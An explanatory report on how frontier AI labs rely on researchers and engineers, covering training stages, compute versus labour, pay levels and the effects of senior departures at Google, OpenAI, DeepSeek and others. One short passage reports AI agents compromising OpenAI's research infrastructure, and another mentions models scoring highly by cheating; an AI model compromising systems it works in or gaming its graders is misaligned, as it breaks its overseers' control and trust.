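# How Frontier AI Labs Depend on Their Technical Staff, and How Automation Could Change That

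## What do frontier AI labs need their technical staff for?

A frontier lab is a company that trains some of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models available. The best-known American ones are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Google's AI division, Google DeepMind, is based in London. The leading Chinese labs include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and the AI teams of the technology group Alibaba.

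A lab's technical staff are the researchers and engineers who design, train, test and run its models. A lab with enough money can rent more chips, but few people have trained a frontier-scale model, so a lab that loses some of them may struggle to replace them. That dependence affects how labs treat their employees and how much say employees have in what a lab does. The dependence may be changing, because AI systems do a growing share of the research work.

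### From pretraining to deployment

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers make one in stages. In pretraining, they run enormous quantities of text through the network on thousands of chips, and after each batch a training program adjusts the parameters so that the network predicts the next piece of text slightly better. This takes weeks or months and gives the model a broad command of language, facts and computer code. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or software repairs, a grader scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers evaluate the model throughout, testing its abilities and checking for dangerous behaviour. In deployment, the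 lab puts the model on servers for customers to use and watches for faults and misuse.

People work at each of these stages. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's account of its own research organisation, describes much of the work as a labour-intensive effort to add improvements to a core model. Researchers design an improvement, write tests to judge it, build the software to try it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and merge the ideas that succeed into the main training run. A failure at any step can delay all the others.

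Researchers first have to choose what to try. They usually have more ideas than chips to test them on, so they try an idea on a small model, repeat the test on a larger one, and put the idea into the main run only if the gain holds up. At each size they have to decide whether the result justifies a larger test. They also have to design the experiments, choosing what to vary, what to compare it with and what to measure. OpenAI's *From hypothesis to dashboard in an hour* (2026) describes, for example, how Aidan McLaughlin, a researcher there, forms hypotheses about training data and has the company's coding tool, Codex, turn them into interactive charts. The charts show patterns in the data that can lead to new training techniques.

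Engineers then write the training software, which splits the model and its data across thousands of chips, keeps the chips synchronized and saves copies of the model during training. They also write lower-level code, short programs called kernels that do the arithmetic on each chip. If better kernels let a run process 10 percent more text per hour, the lab gains about as much as it would from renting 10 percent more chips.

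Large training runs also break down. In 2022 researchers at Meta described training OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, on 992 chips. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts over about two months. When the model's error rose sharply, the engineers went back to an earlier saved copy and lowered the learning rate, the setting that controls how much each step changes the parameters. Hardware and software have improved since then, but runs have also grown.

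Safety staff look for unintended behaviour, and what they find can stop a training run that is otherwise going well. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service it used for training, which provides isolated software environments for models to work in. The service came back with tighter restrictions, and reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted their workflows.

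At OpenAI, AI agents now write much of the code and do much of the troubleshooting, but people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The company sorted its agents' output into the research group Epoch AI's categories of AI research (deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating) and found that high-level planning made up only a very small fraction of it.

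### Compute, data, algorithms and people

Progress in AI depends on four main inputs: compute, data, algorithms and labour. Compute is the computing power labs use to train and run models and to carry out experiments. Data is the text, code, images and practice tasks that models learn from. Algorithms are the methods of training, and better ones reach the same capability with less compute. People supply the labour, which also affects the other inputs. They select and clean the data, and they find better algorithms by running experiments, which use compute.

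*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) tries to measure how much labour matters, using a simple economic model of research output that gives labour an elasticity of 0.8. That means 1 percent more labour yields about 0.8 percent more output. Doubling the number of researchers, with everything else unchanged, would multiply output by 2^0.8, or about 1.74. The paper also treats Moore's law, the long exponential growth in the power of chips, as the main driver of past progress. Both findings can hold if computing power grew much faster than the research workforce.

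*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) offers a first estimate of how far compute can replace people, measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is high, a lab that is short of researchers can make up the difference with more compute, or the reverse. When σ is close to zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like lorries and drivers. In the paper's baseline model, compute and labour are strong substitutes, but in an alternative version that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, σ is about zero. If the baseline estimate is right, a lab that is losing staff could compensate by buying more chips, whereas under the alternative it would not have the people to use them. The data on research compute and wages are thin, so neither estimate deserves much confidence.

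A frontier lab can certainly turn money into compute quickly. Anthropic held more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026). The company's October filing to sell shares to the public listed $637 billion of computing commitments, and an amended version that added third-quarter results put them at $895.4 billion. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the company took on $5 billion of short-term compute in that quarter. Its entire bill for compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year was $8.9 billion, according to *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (EconoTimes, 2026). Personnel cost $3.2 billion over the same six months.

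Labs can also move compute from one use to another easily, and usually faster than specialists can change subject. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on a model called Astra, after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. About 85 percent of the freed capacity went to other models.

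Adding compute takes time because it requires building chip factories, data centres and power supply. But a rich lab can outbid others for existing capacity, and the chips work as well for the new tenant as for the old one. An engineer hired from a rival, however, arrives without the colleagues, code and records that made up much of their usefulness. Hiring from a rival also doesn't increase the number of people who have trained frontier models, which grows only as fast as the labs give newcomers a chance to do it.

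Anthropic's growth illustrates how a lab with money can hire many people and still have few with long experience there. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* counted 300 employees at Anthropic in 2023, up from 85 at the start of that year, and 770 at OpenAI. Anthropic had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes's figures from the filing. Even if nobody had left in those 21 months, more than four in five employees would have been there for less than two years. The 5,300 includes sales, legal and other staff, so the technical staff is smaller. OpenAI's British arm had an average headcount of 110 in 2025, according to company accounts cited in Ingham (2026), *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*.

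Demand is also shifting towards the people who take longest to train. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that junior posts make up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring than before. Its hiring managers increasingly stress autonomy and judgement over technical knowledge of a particular field.

### Know-how, judgement and bargaining power

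Experienced staff contribute, among other things, tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people gain by doing the work and do not fully write down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who named the idea, summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". Suppose a model's error jumps in the third week of pretraining. The cause might be a faulty chip, a bad batch of data or a disturbance that will pass on its own. A written guide can list all of these, but an engineer who has watched dozens of runs may recognise the cause from the shape of the error curve.

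Labs pass on such knowledge mostly through conversation. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours where researchers could bring experiments that had gone wrong. Attendance declined during 2026 as coding agents became good at troubleshooting, and one team has stopped holding them. So agents could recover at least some of this knowledge from code and logs.

Research taste is skill at judging which ideas and experiments are worth the compute they would use. For example, a new way of mixing the training data might make a small model slightly better. The gain might grow in a larger model or disappear, and a test at full scale could occupy thousands of chips for weeks. A lab may have dozens of candidates like this at any time. A researcher with good taste picks more of the ones that still work at scale, so the lab wastes less compute on the rest.

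When very few people have such knowledge or judgement, the lab faces key-person risk, which is the harm an organisation would suffer if one or a few people left or could no longer work. This risk is likely in chip-level code, because few programmers write it well and every training run relies on it. Scott Gray joined OpenAI in 2016 and co-wrote a set of specialised kernels that it released in 2017. In August 2026 he changed his online profile to describe himself as independent and as OpenAI's former "GPU geek" (a GPU is the type of chip that most labs train on), according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *万亿IPO前大震荡！OpenAI三天走俩高管，十年元老改简介走人* (2026). The harm from such a departure depends on how many colleagues can maintain and rewrite the code.

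Scarcity also gives employees staff leverage, which is the power they have over a company's decisions because it needs their work. Suppose only a dozen engineers can keep a lab's reinforcement learning runs stable, and they refuse to start a run until certain safety tests are ready. Managers could fire them, but the lab would keep paying for its chips every day until someone else learned the job, so the managers have a strong reason to negotiate.

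*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) described the best researchers as so scarce that they hold enormous leverage over their employers. For example, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. It is unclear how much the researchers influenced his decision, since executives were also adapting to a wider political backlash against AI.

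### Individuals, teams and the whole workforce

A lab can depend on a few individuals, on intact teams, or on its workforce as a whole. Each kind of dependence fails differently, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

A lab that depends on one person for a particular skill loses it suddenly when that person leaves. If the only person who understands a piece of chip-level code resigns, the code still runs, but nobody can adapt it to next year's chips. Managers can reduce this risk by asking for documentation, training a deputy or offering the person more money to stay. These measures work less well for research taste, which is harder to hand over.

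A team can fail if many of its members leave at once, even when each of them is replaceable. In reinforcement learning, some people build the tasks and graders, others keep the chips running, and others check whether the model is earning high scores by cheating. They share code and habits, and they know whom to ask about what. If all eight members of such a team leave one at a time over two years, each newcomer can learn from the other seven. If all eight leave in the same week, perhaps for the same rival, their replacements have nobody to learn from. A lab's overall attrition, the share of staff who leave in a given period, is therefore a poor guide to the damage, because the number of departures is the same in both cases.

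A lab depends on its workforce as a whole, as well as on star researchers and particular teams, because it needs a great many hours of competent work to fix bugs, run tests, keep servers up and answer for what its models do. It can lose those hours gradually, if people leave faster than it can hire and train replacements, or all at once, if a large part of the staff refuses to work or threatens to leave. Deputies and good documentation would not help if half the company walked out. A lab can match a rival's offer to one researcher, but it may be unable to do the same for thousands.

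Automation may also affect the three at different times. An agent that fixes broken experiments reduces the number of workers a lab needs, but the lab still relies just as much on the person who chooses which experiments to run.

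## Why are a few researchers worth so much to a lab?

The economist Sherwin Rosen explained in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) how people of nearly equal ability can earn very unequal pay. Recordings let a singer sell to listeners everywhere, and most listeners will choose a slightly better singer over a slightly worse one. As the market grows, the same difference in talent therefore leads to a larger difference in income.

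At a frontier lab, compute takes the place of the audience. A researcher's decisions about data, training methods or model design affect how much the lab gets out of thousands of chips, so a slightly better decision improves the return on all of them. Robert H. Frank, another economist, describes the same effect in the hiring of chief executives. If a company would earn $10 billion a year under one candidate and 3 percent more under another, the second candidate is worth an extra $300 million a year.

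A lab can't replace a strong researcher with several weaker ones for the same money. Autor (2026), in slides for an MIT economics course, calls this indivisibility, meaning that employers can't merge many workers into one "super-worker" and so have to assign one person to each job. For example, a training run uses one mixture of data, and combining five mediocre judgements about that mixture doesn't produce a good judgement. Pay then depends partly on the resources that come with the job, and need not be proportional to skill.

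### A worked example

Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year on compute, and one researcher finds a training method that gets the same results with 2 percent less compute, saving $200 million a year. If someone else would have found it three months later, the researcher contributed only $50 million of those savings. The lab also has to decide what to pay before knowing whether the idea will work. If the idea has a 10 percent chance of success, its expected value is $5 million.

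The same idea from the same person is worth far less to a smaller lab:

| | Lab spending $10 billion a year | Lab spending $100 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Saving of 2 percent over a full year | $200 million | $2 million |
| Saving over three months | $50 million | $500,000 |
| Expected value at a 10 percent chance of success | $5 million | $50,000 |

Small differences in research taste are also worth a lot of money. A researcher at the larger lab who tries ten such ideas a year, each with a 10 percent chance of success, contributes $50 million a year on average, before the cost of testing the ideas. A colleague who tries as many ideas, each with a 12 percent chance, contributes $60 million, or $10 million more.

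These figures depend heavily on the three-month lead. If a colleague would have found the method a week later, the expected value of one idea falls from $5 million to less than $400,000. If nobody else would have found it for a year, the value rises to $20 million. A brilliant researcher in a crowded field may therefore be worth less to a lab than a good one nobody can replace.

Real budgets have already passed the one in the example. Anthropic's compute bill rose from $2.3 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Saving 2 percent of the whole bill would have been worth nearly four times as much in 2026 as in 2025, even if nobody had become more skilled. However, the bill includes the cost of serving customers, which a better training method may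 not reduce.

Good judgement can also prevent losses. Wallstreetcn's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a report on hiring at Chinese labs, put the compute cost of one full experiment on a large model at tens of millions of yuan, sometimes more than 100 million (about $14 million). At that price, choosing the wrong direction once can cost more than several researchers earn in a year.

### Bidding against rivals

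A researcher's value to a lab is the most the lab should pay, but actual pay depends on who else is bidding. If only one lab could use an engineer's experience with large training runs, it would need to offer only slightly more than the engineer could earn in another job. When two similar labs compete, they have to outbid each other until one gives up, so most of the value goes to the engineer.

A lab may also pay to keep someone away from a rival. Suppose hiring a researcher would bring a lab $5 million, and losing them to a rival would cost it $3 million in lost business as the rival's model improved. The lab should then be willing to pay up to $8 million. 宁明亮Seerning (2026) argues in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* that buyers base the highest offers on what they would lose if a competitor got the person.

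At least one company seems to have encouraged researchers to leave a competitor just to deprive it of them. An employee of a large Chinese technology company told reporters that it had identified the ten most important people working on a competitor's models and was approaching each of them, according to Wallstreetcn. If they wouldn't join, the company encouraged them to found start-ups and offered to help them find investors, though it would gain no research from those who did.

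### Why high pay doesn't quickly produce more experts

High pay eases this shortage less than it normally would, because newcomers can learn to manage a training run on 10,000 chips only at one of the few organisations that have that many. Many students are learning machine learning, but at a university they can train only small models. A recruiter quoted by Wallstreetcn estimated that about 200 people in China could lead large-scale pretraining. In 2024, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, drew up a list of a few hundred core researchers to pursue. These are informal counts by recruiters, but both are in the hundreds.

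The number of places to learn may be shrinking. A recruiter cited in ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) says that fewer Chinese teams now pretrain their own general-purpose models, and that only about a dozen companies can sustain heavy spending on pretraining. Labs also have a reason to limit who gets this experience, because a lab that puts a newcomer in charge of an expensive run pays for any mistakes, and the newcomer can then take the experience to a rival.

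Fast-growing labs therefore hire many people who trained elsewhere. Nearly three-quarters of Anthropic's researchers had joined within the previous year, according to figures 宁明亮Seerning cites from People in AI, a firm that analyses LinkedIn profiles. Yet their careers had lasted 12 to 16 years on average.

### Meta's recruiting campaign of 2025

In 2025 Meta set out to staff a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, largely by hiring from its rivals. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, recruited in person and took homemade soup to an OpenAI researcher he wanted to hire. Meta also paid about $14.9 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and made Scale's founder Meta's chief AI officer.

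That July, news outlets reported that Meta was offering top researchers signing bonuses of up to $100 million. 宁明亮Seerning reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly confirmed that Meta was making offers. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, also said the offers were real, and called them rather cheap compared with the value the companies were creating. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, denied that anybody had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined various kinds of pay.

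All of these statements are consistent with a package worth $100 million over several years, mostly in shares, but $100 million in cash on the first day would contradict Stone. Everyone involved also had an interest in how large the offers seemed. Altman and Mann ran companies that Meta was recruiting from, and could present the staff who stayed as people who had turned down a fortune. Meta had good reason to keep later candidates from expecting $100 million.

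Curi reported that packages for the most sought-after people later reached hundreds of millions of dollars. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, mentions a researcher who left Meta in September 2026 after a year. Meta had recruited the researcher with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion. Such totals usually count everything a person would receive by staying for the full term. Employees receive most of the shares in instalments, so someone who leaves early may collect only a small part of the total.

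The campaign did little to increase the size of Meta's research staff. In the twelve months to August 2026, the company hired 778 research scientists and lost 785, according to People in AI. These figures come from what people write on their own profiles, so the difference of seven is well within the margin of error. They also cannot show whether the people who arrived were better than those who left.

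### Pay in 2026

The public learns about offers to star researchers mostly through leaks, but Anthropic's filings for its initial public offering (IPO) give audited or company-reported figures for a whole lab. Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on staff in the third quarter of 2026. About $1.1 billion of that was stock, according to *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026). Kabir calculates that the total comes to $106,920 per employee per month, or nearly $1.3 million a year. This average covers all employees, so it is a poor guide to what any particular researcher earns.

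The shares turned out to be worth much more than those expenses suggest. EconoTimes (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion*, calculated that the shares underlying employees' options and stock units were worth $232.5 billion at the IPO price of $83, or about $43.9 million per worker. That is before tax and before what option holders must pay for their shares. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee*, reported that at least 400 early employees stood to have $100 million or more each. Under accounting rules, companies generally value stock awards when they grant them, so the later rise in Anthropic's share price does not appear in its staff costs. Much of this wealth reflects when people joined and how the company fared afterwards, and no employer ever offered them that much.

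Even so, the biggest offers exceed what a chief executive normally earns. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, received $18 million in 2025, mostly in stock (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year*). He also owns a founder's stake worth many times that. Staff at OpenAI's British arm cost an average of £2.3 million each in 2025, as Ingham reported from the company's accounts.

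Chinese labs file no comparable figures, so the evidence there comes from recruiters and employees. The interviews in Wallstreetcn suggest roughly this scale, converted here at about 7.2 yuan to the dollar:

| Group | Annual package | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Leading researchers | Over 100 million yuan ($14 million) | A few in each company's model team |
| Well-known specialists | Over 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) | 10 to 20 at each large company |
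| Most sought-after new graduates | 5 million yuan or more ($700,000) | Dozens at each company |
| Ordinary model researchers | 2 to 3 million yuan ($280,000 to $420,000) | The largest group |

Pay has risen for interns and ordinary researchers too. Doctoral interns in core areas can earn 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day, while two years earlier the average was about 10,000 yuan a month. An ordinary researcher would now expect at least 2 million yuan a year, double what it was a year earlier.

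ChinaTechNews reports that core specialists with three to five years' experience at ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI usually receive packages of 10 million yuan or more. Recruiters regard anything below 20 million yuan as uncompetitive for senior DeepSeek researchers considering a move. Recruiters often earn a share of the salaries they negotiate, so their figures may be too high. If the figures are about right, a core specialist at a leading Chinese lab costs roughly as much as the average Anthropic employee, lawyers and salespeople included.

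### Staff costs compared with compute

Staff are expensive, but they cost a lab less than its chips. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), Epoch AI examined four older models: OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Meta's OPT-175B and Google's Gemini Ultra. Researchers and engineers accounted for 29 to 49 percent of each model's development cost with their equity included, and 21 to 33 percent without it. The percentage changed little between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although hardware costs rose from $4 million to $90 million. Epoch AI warned against projecting these percentages onto later models.

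According to Anthropic's accounts, staff made up 26 percent of its combined spending on staff and compute in the first half of 2026. This is slightly below Epoch AI's range of 29 to 49 percent, which also includes stock. The two estimates are only roughly comparable, because Anthropic's staff costs include people who do no research, which raises the proportion, and its compute costs include serving customers, which lowers it.

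The change over time is more informative because it compares Anthropic with itself. EconoTimes reported that personnel costs grew by 486 percent in a year, which implies that they were about $540 million in the first half of 2025. Compute cost $2.33 billion in that period, so staff accounted for about 19 percent of the combined total. Over the following year, personnel costs grew even faster than compute costs, which almost quadrupled. Most of the increase in personnel costs was stock, and Anthropic attributed it to a larger workforce.

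Less is known about OpenAI. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a financial newsletter by capefearadvisors, OpenAI's leaked accounts for 2025 show costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. Staff therefore accounted for at most slightly more than half of the total, and probably much less, since OpenAI had other suppliers to pay.

### Does the pay reflect productivity?

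The multiplier argument shows that a lab could sensibly pay a researcher tens of millions of dollars, but not that labs can tell which researchers deserve it. The main difficulty is that people produce models together. OpenAI listed 25 contributors to GPT-3 and 284 to GPT-4. Suppose a $50 million saving needs both a new training method from one person and a new kernel from another. Each can truthfully claim to have been worth $50 million, but the lab has only $50 million to divide, and neither its accounts nor its experiments can settle how to divide it. Anthropic's founders have largely avoided this problem by splitting their stakes almost equally (Gerut, 2026, *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*).

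Luck can also look like skill. If 100 equally able researchers each tried three ideas, and every idea had a 10 percent chance of success, about 73 of them would have no successes and about three would have two or more. A recruiter who saw only the results would take those three for stars. By the usual statistical standards, it would take roughly 250 attempts to tell a researcher who succeeds 15 percent of the time from one who succeeds 10 percent of the time. A researcher can run that many small experiments, but not that many frontier-scale ones.

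Studies of executives suggest that employers pay for luck. Acemoglu (2015), in *Superstars and Top Inequality*, cites research by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan which found that chief executives without effective boards received larger rewards for events outside their control, such as changes in the oil price. AI labs may judge researchers better than weak boards judge executives, because colleagues see how someone works as well as the results. According to ChinaTechNews, Chinese employers have become more selective and now concentrate on people who have delivered complete projects at leading labs. Completed projects are a better test than a list of publications, though this test still rewards people who happened to be on a successful team.

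Some expensive hires seem to have been worth the money. Zhou Chang, who had led work at Alibaba on models that handle images as well as text, moved to ByteDance in 2024 for a package of at least 10 million yuan. Wallstreetcn credits Zhou with rapidly advancing ByteDance's work on such models, which became the basis of its successful video generator, Seedance. But ByteDance also had plenty of chips and many other researchers, and reporters seldom write about expensive hires who made no difference.

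Researchers' pay may also be high because the companies hiring them are rich. The four largest cloud companies plan to spend more than $700 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026, up from about $410 billion in 2025, and 宁明亮Seerning argues that researchers' pay will stay high only as long as that money lasts. Tencent's capital spending in a single quarter was 52.8 billion yuan, about 6,600 times the 8 million yuan that one Chinese company reportedly offered a new graduate. A company with that budget could pay a researcher several times too much with little effect on its finances. Anthropic is in a similar position, having raised $141 billion and spent little of it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

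Sudden jumps in pay support this view. ChinaTechNews reported that in late 2025 a large Chinese technology company offered engineers at leading start-ups three times their salaries, and that the start-ups had to raise pay to about 10 million yuan to keep them. The engineers had not become three times as productive. But they weren't necessarily overpaid afterwards, because they may have been badly underpaid while few companies were bidding for them.

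So far the boom has made the two explanations hard to separate, because the companies whose spending on chips makes good decisions more valuable also have the cash for large offers. A downturn in which labs ran short of cash but kept using their existing chips would help, because researchers' decisions would still affect billions of dollars' worth of compute. If pay fell steeply then, that would suggest that much of it had depended on the employers' wealth.

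## What happens to a lab when its key people leave?

When a key researcher leaves a lab, the damage is hard to see, even if that person's judgement is worth tens of millions of dollars a year. The lab goes on releasing models that the person helped to build, colleagues take over the work, and nobody can observe how the lab would have done if the person had stayed. The best evidence comes from a handful of recent departures and from studies of scientists and inventors who suddenly lost a colleague.

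### Google's losses in 2026

Google lost six prominent researchers between June and August 2026. Noam Shazeer, who went to OpenAI in June, was a co-author of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models. Less than two years earlier, Google had spent $2.7 billion on a deal that brought him back from a start-up, according to 虎嗅网's *Google DeepMind高层变动* (2026). Southern's *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (2026) reported that John Jumper left for Anthropic in the same week as Shazeer's departure. Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

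On August 5 Google announced that its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was leaving after 27 years. Dean had helped design the systems that let Google process data on thousands of machines at once. According to Google's memo, he was starting a business with Sanjay Ghemawat, a longtime collaborator. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4* that the new company's website listed two more founders, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain. Their company, Discovery Loop, aims to automate research, from posing a question to evaluating the results. Google invested in it and is providing its first year of compute.

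Dean and Vinyals each described themselves online as a co-lead of Gemini, Google's main family of models, and Southern gives Shazeer the same title. Gemini therefore lost three of its leaders in less than two months. An experienced deputy, Koray Kavukcuoglu, took charge of the next model, Gemini 4. He was Google DeepMind's chief technology officer and had worked there for 13 years.

Jumper's old team fared worse. According to *诺奖得主卸任、AI元老出走，谷歌市值一日蒸发1800亿美元* (刘 and 吕, 2026), nearly a quarter of the original AlphaFold group have left, and Google has moved the others to Gemini, coding tools, genomics and other projects. On those figures, Google's reassignments did more to break up the team than resignations did.

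### The share price and the Gemini delays

Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, closed 3.8 percent lower on August 5, a loss of about $175 billion, according to 虎嗅网. SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026) put the fall at more than 4 percent.

The day's change in share price doesn't measure what Dean, or all four founders together, were worth to Google, because it combines investors' reactions to several pieces of news. On the same day, Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and ran DeepMind, gave up its daily management to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Kavukcuoglu began reporting directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

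The fall was also far too large to reflect only the loss of four people's work. Meta's 2025 offer to Andrew Tulloch, one of the biggest that a lab has reportedly made to a researcher, was worth up to $1.5 billion over at least six years, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. If the four founders accounted for even half of the $175 billion, investors were valuing each of them at about $22 billion. Investors more likely took the departures as a sign of trouble they couldn't see from outside. They were already nervous, since Alphabet's shares had fallen on AI news three times in the previous six weeks, and the company had just reported its first quarter of negative free cash flow.

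Some of that news concerned Gemini 3.5 Pro, which Google had repeatedly postponed. *Google's AI leadership shake-up puts Gemini execution and research retention under pressure* (Hsiao, 2026) discusses the delays and the departures together. The August departures can't have caused the delays, which came first, though Shazeer's exit in June might have contributed to the later delays. 刘 and 吕 report that people in the industry mostly blame Google's strict safety reviews and long chains of approval. Slow approvals could also have driven researchers away, in which case the delays and the departures would have the same cause.

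Google has since released Gemini 4, which as of December 2026 is among the strongest publicly available models. Google could evidently finish a model without the people who left. But Kavukcuoglu was already leading Gemini 4's development in August, so many of the important decisions were probably made before the departures. Later models will be a better test of how well Google can develop models without those people.

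### Thinking Machines, Qwen and DeepSeek

Google still has thousands of other researchers, but a start-up may have little besides its founding team. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. Within months, the company raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion, before it had a product. One co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, left for Meta that October. In January 2026 two more, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, went back to OpenAI, along with a colleague, Sam Schoenholz.

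Murati made Soumith Chintala chief technology officer in Zoph's place. Chintala co-created PyTorch, the software in which most researchers build neural networks. In March the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to invest in Thinking Machines and to supply it with at least a gigawatt of computing systems, so the company could still get money and chips. The loss to its research is harder to judge, because when the three left in January, the company's only product was a tool for adapting models that other developers had made.

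Alibaba's case is closer to Google's. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of its Qwen models, announced his resignation in March 2026, and other senior members of the team left at around the same time. Alibaba released new Qwen models the following month, but that was too soon to show how the departures affected Qwen's work, because a model released in April is mostly finished in March. Lin had also been Qwen's best-known representative among foreign developers, many of whom build on its free models, and benchmarks don't measure the loss of that role.

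DeepSeek, whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, has lost several of the researchers behind its best-known work. Luo Fuli moved to the phone maker Xiaomi to lead its work on AI models. Guo Daya, one of R1's main authors, left in early 2026, reportedly for ByteDance. DeepSeek's next major model, V4, arrived in April 2026, later than many people had expected. As with Gemini, technical problems began before the most damaging departure. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that difficulties with Huawei's chips were delaying DeepSeek's next model.

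All three companies carried on, but none of them has had long enough to show what it would have achieved with its old staff.

### How OpenAI recovered twice

Dario Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020, and 14 other researchers eventually followed him to Anthropic, according to Contrary Research, an investment firm's research site. The group included several of the people behind GPT-3, then the largest language model OpenAI had built. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, twenty months after Amodei left, so the people who stayed must have made most of the decisions behind it. GPT-4 is therefore much stronger evidence of recovery than a release one month after a resignation.

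A second wave of departures came in 2024. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, left in May, as did Jan Leike, who ran a safety team with him and publicly criticised the company as he left. John Schulman, a co-founder, moved to Anthropic in August. Murati, Zoph and the chief research officer, Bob McGrew, announced on the same day in September that they were leaving. That month OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and in December it announced a stronger successor, o3. Some of the people who left had worked on the research behind these models.

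OpenAI had advantages that other labs may lack. Microsoft was paying for its compute, OpenAI's fame attracted recruits, and most of the research staff stayed through each wave of departures. Labs that lost more of their staff did worse. In 2024, for example, Microsoft hired the leaders and most of the staff of Inflection, a start-up with its own frontier-scale models, and Inflection stopped competing at the frontier. Looking only at labs that are still famous leaves out cases like this and can make departures seem less harmful than they are.

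The 2020 departures also hurt OpenAI commercially. OpenAI built GPT-4 and ChatGPT without the 15 people who left, but they built Anthropic, its strongest competitor. The research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by 刘 and 吕, estimated annualised revenue in June 2026 at $62 billion for Anthropic and $43.5 billion for OpenAI, though the two companies count sales through partners differently.

### Studies of sudden loss

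It is hard to measure the effect of losing someone by studying resignations, because people choose when to leave and often do so when the work is already going badly. Unexpected deaths avoid most of this problem. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) examined 112 eminent life scientists who died early and unexpectedly. It compared their collaborators with similar scientists whose eminent co-authors were still alive. After the deaths, the collaborators' output of papers, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover.

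The loss affected people who worked on similar ideas, and physical closeness mattered less. A later study, the economist Fabian Waldinger's *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), is consistent with this. It found that when the Nazi government dismissed scientists from German universities, the colleagues who remained in their departments did not become measurably less productive, even if they had lost someone outstanding.

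If the same percentages held at a lab, and 100 people there worked on the same problems as the person who left, the lab would lose the equivalent of another five to eight researchers. The true figure is probably lower, because a manager can appoint a successor the next day, whereas an academic has to find a new collaborator, and because the leaver's code and experimental records stay behind. But someone who joins a rival can no more help former colleagues than someone who has died, and may be working against them.

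Most technical staff are not stars, so the evidence on ordinary inventors may be more relevant. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) linked American tax records to patents and tracked inventors after a co-inventor died at 60 or younger. Eight years later, the survivors earned 4 percent less than comparable inventors who had not lost a co-inventor, and their patent output, weighted by how often later patents cited it, was 15 percent lower. The effect came mainly from close-knit teams. People who have worked together for a long time become more productive together, and they lose that advantage when one of them leaves.

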